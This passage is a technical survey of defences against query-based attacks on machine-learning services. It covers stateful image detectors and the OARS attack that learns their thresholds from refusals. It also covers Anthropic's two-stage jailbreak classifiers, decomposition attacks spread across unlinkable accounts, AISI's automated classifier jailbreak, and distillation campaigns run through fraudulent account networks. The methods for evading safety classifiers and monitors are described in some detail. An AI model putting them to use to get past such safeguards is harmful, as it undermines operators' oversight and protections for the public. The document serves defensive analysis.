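Here α_det is the share of attack queries the detector catches, and α_fp is the share of honest queries it flags. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. When d is 1, 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β) is the chance that the noise moves a value from the centre of its rounding interval into another interval. The catch rate cannot exceed 100% minus the product of this chance and the share of honest queries left unflagged.

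If d is 1 and the detector flags 0.1% of honest queries, the catch rate can be at most 95.5% when β is 0.25, 68.3% when β is 0.5, and 38.4% when β is 1. Accepting a hundred times as many false positives, or 10% of honest queries, raises the limit at β = 0.5 only to 71.4%.

This formula is correct for whole pictures but too loose to be useful. With d = 3,072, the term (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d is almost zero, so the limit is nearly 100%. The noise only has to move one of the d values out of its interval, and the chance of that is at least 1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d. Replacing the first term with this expression gives a limit that is the same when d is 1 and tighter when d is larger.

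Hooda and colleagues also proved a general version for detectors that encode pictures and compare distances. Suppose the encoder stretches every distance by a factor between K_L and K_U, and let M be the average distance between two honest pictures. To keep false positives at α_fp, the operator cannot set the threshold above K_U × M / (1 − α_fp), or too many honest pairs would fall within it. The catch rate is then at most the probability that the attacker's noise is shorter than

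r = (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − α_fp)

An encoder never shrinks distances more than it stretches them, so r is at least M. The limit therefore matters only when the noise is about as large as the distance between two unrelated pictures. Real attacks stay far below that distance. Li and colleagues found that successive queries in three attacks on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of benign pictures.

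Experiments provide better evidence for the trade-off. Hooda and colleagues measured false positives for Blacklight and a similar detector called PIHA on samples of up to a million pictures from each of two collections. In every combination they tested, catching more attack queries meant flagging more benign pictures, and noisier attack queries made the trade-off worse. Noise also hurts the attacker, because directions estimated from widely scattered probes are less effective at making the model fail.

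### Base rates

A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare attacks are. Take an invented service that receives 10 million queries a day, of which 100 come from attackers. Its detector catches 95% of attack queries and flags 0.1% of honest ones:

| | Queries a day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| From attackers | 100 | 95 |
| From honest users | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

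Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. An operator who banned the sender of every flagged query could ban thousands of customers a day to stop a few attackers. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

Research tests are seldom large enough to establish such a rate. To check whether pooling everyone's queries would cause false alarms, Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 spoken commands, and found no false matches. But finding none in 117,577 photographs is still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of one in 39,000. In the invented service, that would mean about 250 false flags a day.

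Counting flags per account helps much more than modestly improving the detector. Suppose the invented service has about 500,000 honest accounts, each sending 20 queries a day, and the operator acts only on accounts that reach three flags in a day. If false flags were random and independent, about one honest account across the whole service would reach that limit every two days. An attacker who sent all 100 queries from one account would get about 95 flags, while one who spread them across 100 accounts would get at most one flag per account and never reach the limit.

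### Honest traffic that resembles an attack

False flags, however, are concentrated among customers whose ordinary work involves sending many similar inputs. The published rates barely reflect these customers, because the pictures in standard test collections are mostly unrelated to one another. The designs of the two image detectors determine how they would treat these customers.

Consecutive video frames are close to a worst case for these detectors. A customer who submits a clip frame by frame, at 25 frames a second, fills the memory of the detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner with 50 near-copies in two seconds, and the next frame is likely to be flagged. Blacklight could flag the second frame if the camera is still, because most of the windows would be unchanged. An operator who wants to serve such customers could accept a clip as a single request, or apply a different threshold to accounts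 registered for video.

A photographer who uploads a burst of 20 shots of one bird would probably pass the older detector, because at least 30 of the 50 nearest neighbours would come from outside the burst and keep the average distance high. Blacklight needs only one close match, so it could flag the second shot. However, the older detector's tolerance also lets an attacker make 50 undetected queries on each new account.

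Blacklight will always flag a developer whose program resends the same picture after a lost connection, because identical pictures have identical fingerprints and all 50 hashes match. If the service refuses the query and the program automatically tries again, every retry fails until the operator clears the store. For exact copies, the service can simply return its earlier answer. An attacker learns nothing from the repeat if the classifier always gives the same picture the same label.

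Li and colleagues chose to refuse flagged queries instead of banning accounts, partly because an honest user who is wrongly flagged then loses only one answer.

### Two-stage screening at Anthropic

Text is harder to compare than pictures, since two requests can share most of their words but differ completely in purpose. Operators of language models therefore rely heavily on safety classifiers that judge content. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its first such system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier checked the user's input and a second checked the model's output. The company trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what was allowed.

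Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe its successor, which is aimed at help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has two stages:

1. A linear probe monitors every exchange. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the main model computes anyway while writing its answer, so it costs almost nothing to run.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate language model trained as a classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The system blocks the exchange if the score is too high.

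Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because an honest user it flags gets a second check rather than a refusal. In a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05% during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the first system, and contrasts the 0.05% flag rate with an earlier refusal rate of 0.38% on harmless queries.

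Cunningham and colleagues also compared four designs more directly by hiring people to attack each one. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost, first design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
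| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in computation is large and clear. The fall in refusals is smaller than the contrast with 0.38% suggests, because the updated version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries, and the two intermediate designs refused fewer than the final one. The evidence that the final system is more robust than the third design is weak, because the final system's rate is based on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and the third design's rate would have produced about 1.7 in the same number. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that made the final system answer all eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Expert testers outside the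 reward programme had found universal jailbreaks for the third design, which are methods that work across most of the forbidden questions in a field.

A system that flags 0.05% of its queries would still flag 5,000 a day if it received 10 million. Some of those would be real attempts at misuse, so the false positive rate is somewhat lower than 0.05%.

### Misuse spread over several requests or accounts

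The two-stage system judges one exchange at a time, so it can miss misuse when each exchange looks harmless on its own. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment. Help with a cover letter or an interview question is an ordinary request, and the fraud becomes visible only when someone looks at the requests together.

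To measure the problem, Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that capable models could answer, safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. This left fifty biology questions and others on cybersecurity. The researchers then compared asking a model directly, using known jailbreaks, and spreading the task over several harmless-looking requests, with at most twelve calls to the model per question. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and spreading the task raised it to 50.6%. The questions were multiple choice, so an attacker could guess some correctly, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

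Brown and colleagues propose an account-level detector for text, which they consider promising. It keeps a user's past requests and answers, weighs them together, and blocks the user if they point to misuse. However, it depends on the user keeping the same account.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attackers who spread their requests over identities that the operator cannot connect. They used 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests that called for the same capabilities as the attacks. A monitoring policy could deny at most 1% of those honest requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten policies, including one that was given the exact operation each request served, either failed to stop the attacks or broke these limits. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on the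 first attempt and always by the second.

The limits were not especially strict, since even 0.5% is ten times the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged. However, the honest requests were chosen to be hard to distinguish from the attacks, so a service that receives few such requests might do better.

Sun and colleagues also proved that, against an attacker who follows a fixed strategy and does not retry, the best achievable balance depends entirely on how honest requests for the same capabilities are grouped. A useful defence is possible if those requests come in persistent, recognisable groups, such as the history of a long-standing account, but not if they come from fresh identities that look just like the attacker's. In the second case, a better classifier would not solve the operator's problem, but requiring customers to keep a verified identity might.

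## Refusing suspected queries, and what a refusal tells the attacker

When a detector flags a query, the simplest response is to refuse it openly. An error message, a statement that the system will not help, and silence all count as refusals, because the user can tell that the system did not answer.

Abstention can look the same as refusal from outside, but a classifier abstains because its confidence in any label is low, regardless of who sent the picture. If a blurred photograph could show a cat or a dog, the classifier returns "unknown" to a new customer and an attacker alike. A system that refuses suspected queries may identify a cat with high confidence and still withhold the label because someone sent thirty near-copies of the picture a minute earlier.

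### Why abstention does not stop repeated queries

Goodfellow argued that abstention makes little difference to the test-set attack, in which the attacker finds one mislabelled image and keeps resubmitting it. A classifier that can abstain will presumably do so on many of the images it would otherwise mislabel, but the attacker can search longer for one it still gets wrong. Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of images and abstention removes three quarters of those mistakes. The attacker then needs about 200 tries to find a mistake instead of 50. Over 10,000 queries, the error rate falls only from 99.5% to 98%.

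Abstention does more against attacks that alter an image. HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) treats "unknown" as a failure to get the wanted label. Its search can still run, but it ends at the far edge of the zone where the classifier is unsure, farther from the original image. In this respect abstention works like hardening, because it increases the alteration needed for success but does not respond to the attacker.

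Goodfellow still expected abstention to be useful as part of a larger defence. He wanted models whose boundaries between labels keep moving, but a boundary cannot move far without mislabelling ordinary images. Such a model would therefore stay fairly predictable near its boundaries, and he suggested abstaining there. He also used "abstain" for his classifier that remembers every input and declines to answer repeats, which we call a refusal because the response depends on earlier queries. He thought frequent refusals acceptable where declining to answer is already safe, as with a spam filter that treats any message it declines to judge as spam.

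### Finding a threshold from refusals

A detector that refuses queries for being too similar to earlier ones needs a threshold, and each response shows the attacker which side of it a query fell on. Suppose the system answers a second picture only if its distance from the first is greater than the threshold, and the attacker knows only that the threshold lies between 0 and 100. The attacker sends two pictures 50 apart. If the system refuses the second, the threshold is at least 50, so the attacker tries 75 next. If the system answers, the attacker tries 25. Each response halves the remaining range, so ten responses narrow it by a factor of 1,024, to about a tenth of a unit.

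A refusal gives the attacker useful information about how far apart to space probes. The closer together the probes are, the more accurately they show which direction to change the input, but the more likely they are to be refused by detectors such as Blacklight, which Li and colleagues designed to catch near-copies of earlier queries. The attacker therefore wants the smallest spacing that the detector lets through.

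### How OARS uses refusals

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, developed a way to find that spacing, called oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS). It modifies an existing attack in two stages:

1. Adapt. The attacker sends a batch of probes with a certain amount of random noise and counts the refusals. If there are too many, the attacker raises the noise level; otherwise the attacker lowers it. Each batch halves the range of levels left to try.
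2. Resample. The attacker runs the original attack at the level just found. Whenever the system refuses a query, the attacker discards it and draws a substitute.

The detector scores some probes as more similar than others even when they have the same noise level, so one refusal proves little and the attacker needs to send probes in batches. For NES on CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues halved the range of possible noise levels ten times, using 20 probes each time. Those 200 queries narrow the range from between 0.05 and 0.5 to a window less than 0.0005 wide. The attacker can tune the attack's step size in the same way. When the attack blends two pictures to find the boundary between labels, OARS stops halving before successive blends become similar enough to trigger a refusal. The attacker does not need to know which detector the service uses.

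Feng and colleagues strengthened six attacks. NES and Square use the classifier's scores, while HSJA, QEBA, SurFree and the Boundary Attack use only its labels. Each attack had up to 100,000 queries per image and ran on 100 images from each collection, including CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity faces. The unmodified attacks never succeeded against Blacklight. With OARS, they did as follows:

| Attack with OARS, against Blacklight | CIFAR-10: success (mean queries) | ImageNet: success (mean queries) | CelebA-HQ: success (mean queries) |
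|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) | 100% (7,719) |
| Square | 93% (218) | 84% (173) | 96% (211) |
| HSJA | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) | 77% (31,512) |
| QEBA | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) | 93% (8,931) |
| SurFree | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) | 98% (167) |
| Boundary | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) | 73% (1,974) |

The query counts are averages over successful attacks only. PIHA is a similar detector that uses a different kind of fingerprint. The six attacks succeeded against it on 46% to 100% of images, depending on the attack and the image collection. A third detector, IIoT-SDA, protects a classifier that recognises malware on industrial devices. The Boundary Attack succeeded against it 30% of the time and the other five attacks at least 97% of the time, although SurFree had already reached 91% without modification.

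Feng and colleagues summarise their results as a rise in attack success from almost 0% to almost 100%. The best attack on each combination of detector and dataset did reach almost 100%, but the weaker attacks succeeded much less often. The starting figure also makes the detectors look more effective than they were, because Feng and colleagues stopped each unmodified attack at its first refusal. They separately tested attackers who replaced refused queries but did not tune the noise. NES, Square, HSJA and QEBA still never succeeded against Blacklight, but SurFree succeeded on 71% to 93% of images. Most of the attacks therefore needed to learn the threshold, but SurFree could usually succeed just by replacing refused queries.

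The refusals did make attacks more expensive. NES needed about 900 queries to attack an undefended CIFAR-10 model and about 1,500 when Blacklight was defending it. At the prices that commercial image services charged in 2023, $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest increase, for HSJA on ImageNet, was about $18.

Stricter settings did not stop the attacks. Feng and colleagues lowered Blacklight's threshold for refusing a query from 25 matching hashes out of 50 to about 15. On about a million small pictures, the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time because OARS spaced its queries farther apart in response. When Blacklight and PIHA ran together, attacks still succeeded 63% to 95% of the time.

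A preliminary test suggests that text classifiers have the same weakness. On 100 texts, Blacklight cut the success rate of TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, from 100% to 0%. A version of the attack adapted using the OARS approach succeeded on 78%, but it changed a fifth of the words on average. A reader would be far more likely to notice those changes than a faint pattern in a picture.

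### Giving the attacker less to learn from

Since OARS depends on seeing refusals, an operator might return something that looks like an ordinary answer instead of refusing. Feng and colleagues considered random labels and noisy scores but did not test them. They expected attackers to recognise random answers from their distribution. Random labels could also let an attacker succeed without altering the picture, since sending the same picture twice may return a wrong label. Goodfellow had pointed out that this matters less when the attacker wants one particular label, because with ten possible labels a random answer matches it only a tenth of the time.

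Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, proposed that when a query closely resembles a past one, the system should instead return the stored answer to the past query, so that the attacker learns nothing new about the boundary. An honest customer usually gets the right label, but if a traffic light changes from red to green between two similar photographs, the second may come back labelled "red". An attacker could also recognise a stored answer on a service that returns detailed scores, because two different pictures would have exactly the same scores. The paper's main experiments compare detectors, not responses, so they do not show how well stored answers work against an attacker who expects them.

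Another option is to delay the penalty. *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020), which applies query detection to network traffic, suggests but does not test banning a suspicious internet address after some further queries instead of immediately, so that the attacker is less sure when the detection happened. The attacker would still learn that some query had set off the ban, though not which one. An attacker could give each noise level its own account, send a batch of probes, fill the waiting time with ordinary pictures and see whether the account survives. Ten halvings would take at most ten accounts. The system also keeps answering during the delay. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the Square attack needed only about 17 queries on average to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 model, so a delay of even 20 queries would often be too long.

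The operator could also vary the threshold at random. The OARS attack is already suited to a random threshold, because it measures how often the system refuses a batch of queries, not whether it refuses a single one. If the operator switched randomly between the two Blacklight settings that Feng and colleagues compared, the average false positive rate would be about 0.55%. An attacker who tuned the noise to the stricter setting would also pass the looser one, and should still succeed more than 63% of the time. Feng and colleagues tested several fixed settings, but not one that changes during an attack.

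A fourth option is to answer flagged queries normally and act on the account only after several flags have accumulated. This avoids refusing honest users and doesn't show the attacker which queries were flagged. The drawback is that the attacker receives every answer until the operator acts.

The detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner comes close to this arrangement, because every new account gets 50 queries before it risks a ban. Feng and colleagues beat it on CIFAR-10 without tuning the noise, by running the six standard attacks and moving to a new account after each ban. Square needed 2 accounts on average, SurFree 3 and HSJA 21, and the success rates were 98% to 100%.

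Hiding refusals does not help if an attacker can avoid being flagged without seeing them. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports a randomised attack on ImageNet that Blacklight never detected. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, also evaded Blacklight, using a modified Boundary Attack that needs far fewer probing queries than OARS. Both attacks exploit knowledge of how Blacklight compares images, so to stop them the operator would need a better detector rather than a better response to flagged queries.

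### Detectors proposed since OARS

Wang and colleagues tried to improve the comparison. Their detector, AdvQDet, uses CLIP, a general-purpose image model, to turn each picture into a list of 512 numbers. They adjusted CLIP so that two edited versions of a picture get similar lists, even after someone has altered both to make the lists differ. AdvQDet flags a query if its list is close enough to that of any earlier query from any user.

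In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, OARS did not succeed on any image against AdvQDet with any of the six attacks. Against Blacklight, it succeeded on 37% to 100% of images. AdvQDet flagged the OARS attacks after about three queries on average. The tests compared detectors on three measures that do not include false positives, so they do not show how many honest users each detector would refuse.

Wang and colleagues also tested AdvQDet against attackers who knew about its design. One attacker knew that it was built on CLIP, and another knew every detail of the detector but could not see inside the classifier. In both tests, AdvQDet flagged a query within the first five. The researchers counted one flag as a successful detection, but an attacker using OARS discards refused queries and continues. The researchers also report that attacks with full knowledge of the detector took roughly 100 times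 as many queries to converge, which suggests that AdvQDet slowed them greatly but may not have stopped them.

Another approach judges a whole sequence of queries together. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the earlier one it most resembles, so that the queries form trees. Attacks tend to produce large, orderly trees, because the attacker sends a cluster of queries close to one image, moves a step and sends another cluster. The paper's system, QPA, adds up the similarities along each tree's links and flags trees with unusually high totals. A small neural network then examines the shape of the flagged trees to remove false alarms.

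OARS can space its queries widely enough that no single pair looks suspicious, but the queries still form the tree. QPA reduced OARS's average success rate to 4.08%, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. With unmodified attacks mixed into honest traffic, QPA flagged 0.04% of honest queries on average. It needed about 20 queries to detect an attack, while the older detectors needed about 5 when they detected one at all.

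The designers trained the neural network on examples from every attack algorithm they used in the tests, so an unfamiliar attack might do better. They tried two evasion strategies, OARS and the query blinding of Chen, Carlini and Wagner, but both were aimed at earlier detectors and neither was designed to disguise a tree.

Lee and colleagues combine hidden randomness with a check on the classifier's scores. The first phase rounds colour values using a secret random shift and compares randomly chosen parts of each picture. Once at least 15 similar queries have accumulated, the second phase tests whether each score depends on the ones before it. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores follow a trend, whereas harmless stills from a fixed camera should give scores that vary without a trend.

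This second phase addresses the false alarms caused by honest customers who send similar pictures. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged all 100 sequences of camera stills and 97 of 100 sequences made by adding noise to one picture. The new detector flagged none of these sequences and still caught all 100 attack sequences. A clip of a car slowly approaching the camera might be harder to clear, because its scores could also follow a trend. The detector also takes about 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, so a fast attack could finish before it is detected.

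Its resistance to OARS is less certain. Lee and colleagues tested only the first phase, using two attacks and 20 images from each collection, and report that neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. But their version of OARS also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded on 82% of images with HSJA and 98% with the Boundary Attack, so their version may have been weaker. The first phase also stopped every attack when they removed the random rounding, so the result doesn't show that randomness helps. Lee and colleagues argue that an attacker who knew the design would have to add too much noise, but they did not build such an attack.

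### What an open refusal still achieves

Refusing a suspected query withholds the answer immediately. With an image classifier, the attacker loses one label and can send a slightly different picture. With a language model, the answer itself may be what the attacker wants. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions and is refused learns that this wording failed, but gets none of the instructions. If the operator answers and bans the account later, the attacker still has them.

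An honest user can also see a refusal and appeal it. The photographer whose second shot of a bird gets no label can ask the operator for a review, whereas one who got a wrong label might never complain. Appeals also help the operator find false positives that tests on standard picture collections miss. The operator can correct a mistake without explaining exactly what set off the detector, which matters because attackers can appeal too.

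## Rate limits, bans and attackers with thousands of accounts

An open refusal costs the attacker one answer, and an attacker who expects to need thousands of attempts can afford many refusals. An operator can also restrict the attempts themselves, in four ways:

- A rate limit caps how many queries a user may send per unit of time, such as 100 a day. It slows an attack down, but the attacker gets a new allowance every day.
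- A total budget caps how many queries a user may ever send.
- A ban after a number of flags closes an account once the detector has flagged it, say, ten times. Only suspicious queries count, so an honest user can send a great many others.
- An identity check makes users prove who they are before they get access. It doesn't count queries, but it makes a second account harder to get. Without it, the other three measures restrict accounts, not people.

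Banning an account after it has been flagged is always an active defence. Rate limits, budgets and identity checks are active defences only when the operator imposes them on suspicion, for example by cutting a flagged account from 1,000 queries a day to ten. They don't count when they apply to everyone, because they then treat customers and attackers alike.

### What a limited number of tries buys

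If each try succeeds with chance p, independently of the others, then n tries succeed at least once with chance

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.001, an attacker limited to 100 tries has a 9.5% chance of success. An attacker with 20,000 accounts and 100 tries on each has two million tries and is all but certain to succeed. Just seven accounts would give slightly better than even odds, and 47 would give a 99% chance.

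Hardening lowers p and a budget lowers n. While the attacker's chance of success is small, it is roughly n × p, so cutting either number tenfold cuts that chance about tenfold. But hardening alone is unlikely to make up for 20,000 accounts. To keep that attacker's chance of success at 9.5%, the operator would have to reduce p from one in a thousand to about one in 20 million.

Real tries are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each response gets better odds as the attack goes on, so the formula can understate the risk. It can also overstate the risk, because a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse many similar ones. Some attacks need so few tries that they stay within almost any limit a paying customer would accept. With the test-set attack, for example, an attacker may need only about 50 tries to find a mistake they can repeat.

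### What a ban adds to the price

In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI safeguards, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had beaten two leading safety classifiers. The attack cost about $330 over 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifier and about $210 over 800,000 queries against OpenAI's. It used accounts that were exempt from bans.

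A query therefore cost a twentieth of a cent or less. The totals leave out labour. AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help.

AISI concluded that better classifiers may not be enough if they judge one interaction at a time. It recommended batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Banning an account after repeated flags is a simple form of this, and AISI expected such an attack would probably get a standard account banned. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed measures against this attack.

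A rate limit would do much less. An attacker with one account and a limit of 1,000 queries a day would need 660 days to send 660,000 queries. An attacker with 20,000 accounts would need to send only 33 from each, so none would reach the limit.

AISI did not measure what the attack would cost on accounts that the operator could ban. A rough figure needs four assumptions, all invented:

- The detector flags half of the 660,000 queries.
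- Ten flags bring a ban.
- A new account costs $1.
- The operator cannot tell that two accounts belong to the same attacker.

The attacker then triggers 330,000 flags and uses up 33,000 accounts, which last 20 queries each on average. The accounts cost $33,000, 100 times as much as the queries. That would deter many individuals, but not a large company or a state. The result depends on the price of an account. At one cent each, the accounts would cost $330, and the ban would only double the attacker's total cost.

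### Attacks designed to set off fewer flags

The attacker can also try to trigger fewer flags. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argued in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that researchers had been wrong to count all queries equally when measuring the efficiency of image attacks. Many classifiers screen out forbidden material, such as malware or harmful pictures. A query the classifier labels "forbidden" may get the attacker's account suspended, while one it labels "harmless" attracts no attention.

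In the worked example, ten flags use up a $1 account, so each flag costs the attacker ten cents. A query costs a twentieth of a cent, so the attacker should be willing to send up to 200 extra harmless-looking queries to avoid one flag.

Existing attacks set off many flags because their designers had no reason to avoid them. For example, when an attack uses binary search to find the boundary between a forbidden picture and a harmless one, about half of the blends of the two that it tests fall on the forbidden side. An attacker can instead start from the harmless picture and move towards the forbidden one in small steps, stopping at the first flag. A compromise is to take large steps until the first flag, go back one step, and continue in small steps until the second.

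Suppose the attacker wants to find the boundary to within one part in 1,024. At the prices in the worked example, the three searches compare as follows:

| Search | Queries | Flags | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the interval | 10 | about 5 | about $0.51 |
| Single steps | up to 1,024 | 1 | up to $0.61 |
| Steps of 32, then single steps | up to 64 | 2 | up to $0.23 |

The paper takes its title from an old puzzle with the same trade-off, in which you try to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

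Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks along these lines and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, often with a large increase in total queries. They considered the problem still open because even the new attacks set off many flags. If an attacker on a language model could achieve the largest of these reductions, the 33,000 accounts in the worked example would fall to about 4,500, but results for images don't guarantee that.

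The redesigned searches are also vulnerable to detectors that compare each query with earlier ones. They move between two pictures in many small steps, which produces a long series of near-copies, the pattern Blacklight is designed to detect. If an operator counts both kinds of flag, it is harder for the attacker to avoid one without setting off the other.

### Whether accounts are scarce

The $33,000 estimate assumes that each new account costs an attacker a noticeable amount. The best public evidence on this comes from a different kind of attack, unauthorised distillation, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. A distiller needs a great many answers, so it faces the same limits and bans, even though it doesn't need to get past a safety classifier.

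In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the accounts generated over 16 million exchanges, with more than 13 million from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 from DeepSeek.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts, and that a new account replaces each one Anthropic bans. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

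If these claims are right, these companies were not short of accounts. The network alone had more than 60% of the accounts that the worked example requires.

In February OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models and had used third-party routers to get round the company's access restrictions. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts both disclosures. In an April memo, quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, the White House referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

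Anthropic then accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, Anthropic told two US senators in a letter that Alibaba had used the 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and described campaigns by seven Chinese companies in all. The total may be higher because traffic surged in July, or because Anthropic connected more accounts to Alibaba after it wrote the letter. Both totals depend on what Anthropic could detect and attribute.

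### The companies' replies and the reliability of the claims

The accused companies have said little in public. Fortune's article on the February accusations, Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026), includes no reply from any of the three. CNBC later asked DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba for comment and got no response, according to *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. In September Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*.

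China's commerce ministry replied after US security agencies made similar accusations. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and said that distillation is common practice and that US companies also use it on Chinese models. The spokesperson disputed that distillation is wrong but gave no figures for accounts or exchanges to compare with Anthropic's.

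The NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies in their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Government support adds some weight to the accusations, but the advisory contains at least one timing error. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

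Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, and outsiders cannot inspect its account records, so the exact totals may be unreliable. It is easier to accept the more modest conclusion that a well-funded attacker can get thousands of accounts, because several companies have described the same resale networks.

### How much traffic each account carries

The figures in Anthropic's September report make it possible to estimate how a rate limit would have affected each campaign. The last column gives the average number of exchanges per account per day. This average is rough because it assumes that all the accounts were active throughout.

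| Campaign, as Anthropic describes it | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 day | about 860 |
| Zhipu, cleaning collected answers | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | about 6 |

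A limit of 100 exchanges a day would not have affected the average Xiaomi or Moonshot account. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, would have needed about 770 accounts instead of 273. Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 at its peak, not far above the 25,000 in Anthropic's letter to the senators. So even a limit too strict for many programmers might only have inconvenienced the distillers.

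An operator also cannot rely on volume to identify a distiller, because an average of thirteen requests a day is ordinary use. In Anthropic's example of a typical distillation prompt, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any business might send that prompt. The pattern becomes visible only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

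### Linking accounts that belong together

If accounts are cheap, an operator can try to count flags per attacker rather than per account. To do this, it has to work out which accounts belong together. In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic describes shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and identical request patterns as evidence. Any one of these could have an innocent explanation. Colleagues often share a company card, and students in one class may all send the same question on the same evening. Accounts that share a card, take turns to send requests and use the same template are much harder to explain.

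The US agencies also recommend looking for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage and cheap subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large business. CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that the same advisory lists automated activity around the clock and accounts used from several internet addresses.

Linking accounts by payment card raises the attacker's costs in the worked example. Suppose the attacker runs 100 accounts on each card, and the operator counts flags per card instead of per account. Ten flags now close all 100 accounts, so the attacker needs 33,000 cards. At $10 each, the cards cost $330,000, on top of at least $33,000 for one account per card. Extra accounts on a card don't help the attacker, because they all share the same ten-flag limit.

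An attacker with many accounts will try to leave nothing in common between them. Anthropic says that Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Proxy services also use stolen cards and stolen API keys, the codes a customer's software uses to log in. A stolen card gives the operator the details of a real person who has no connection to the attack.

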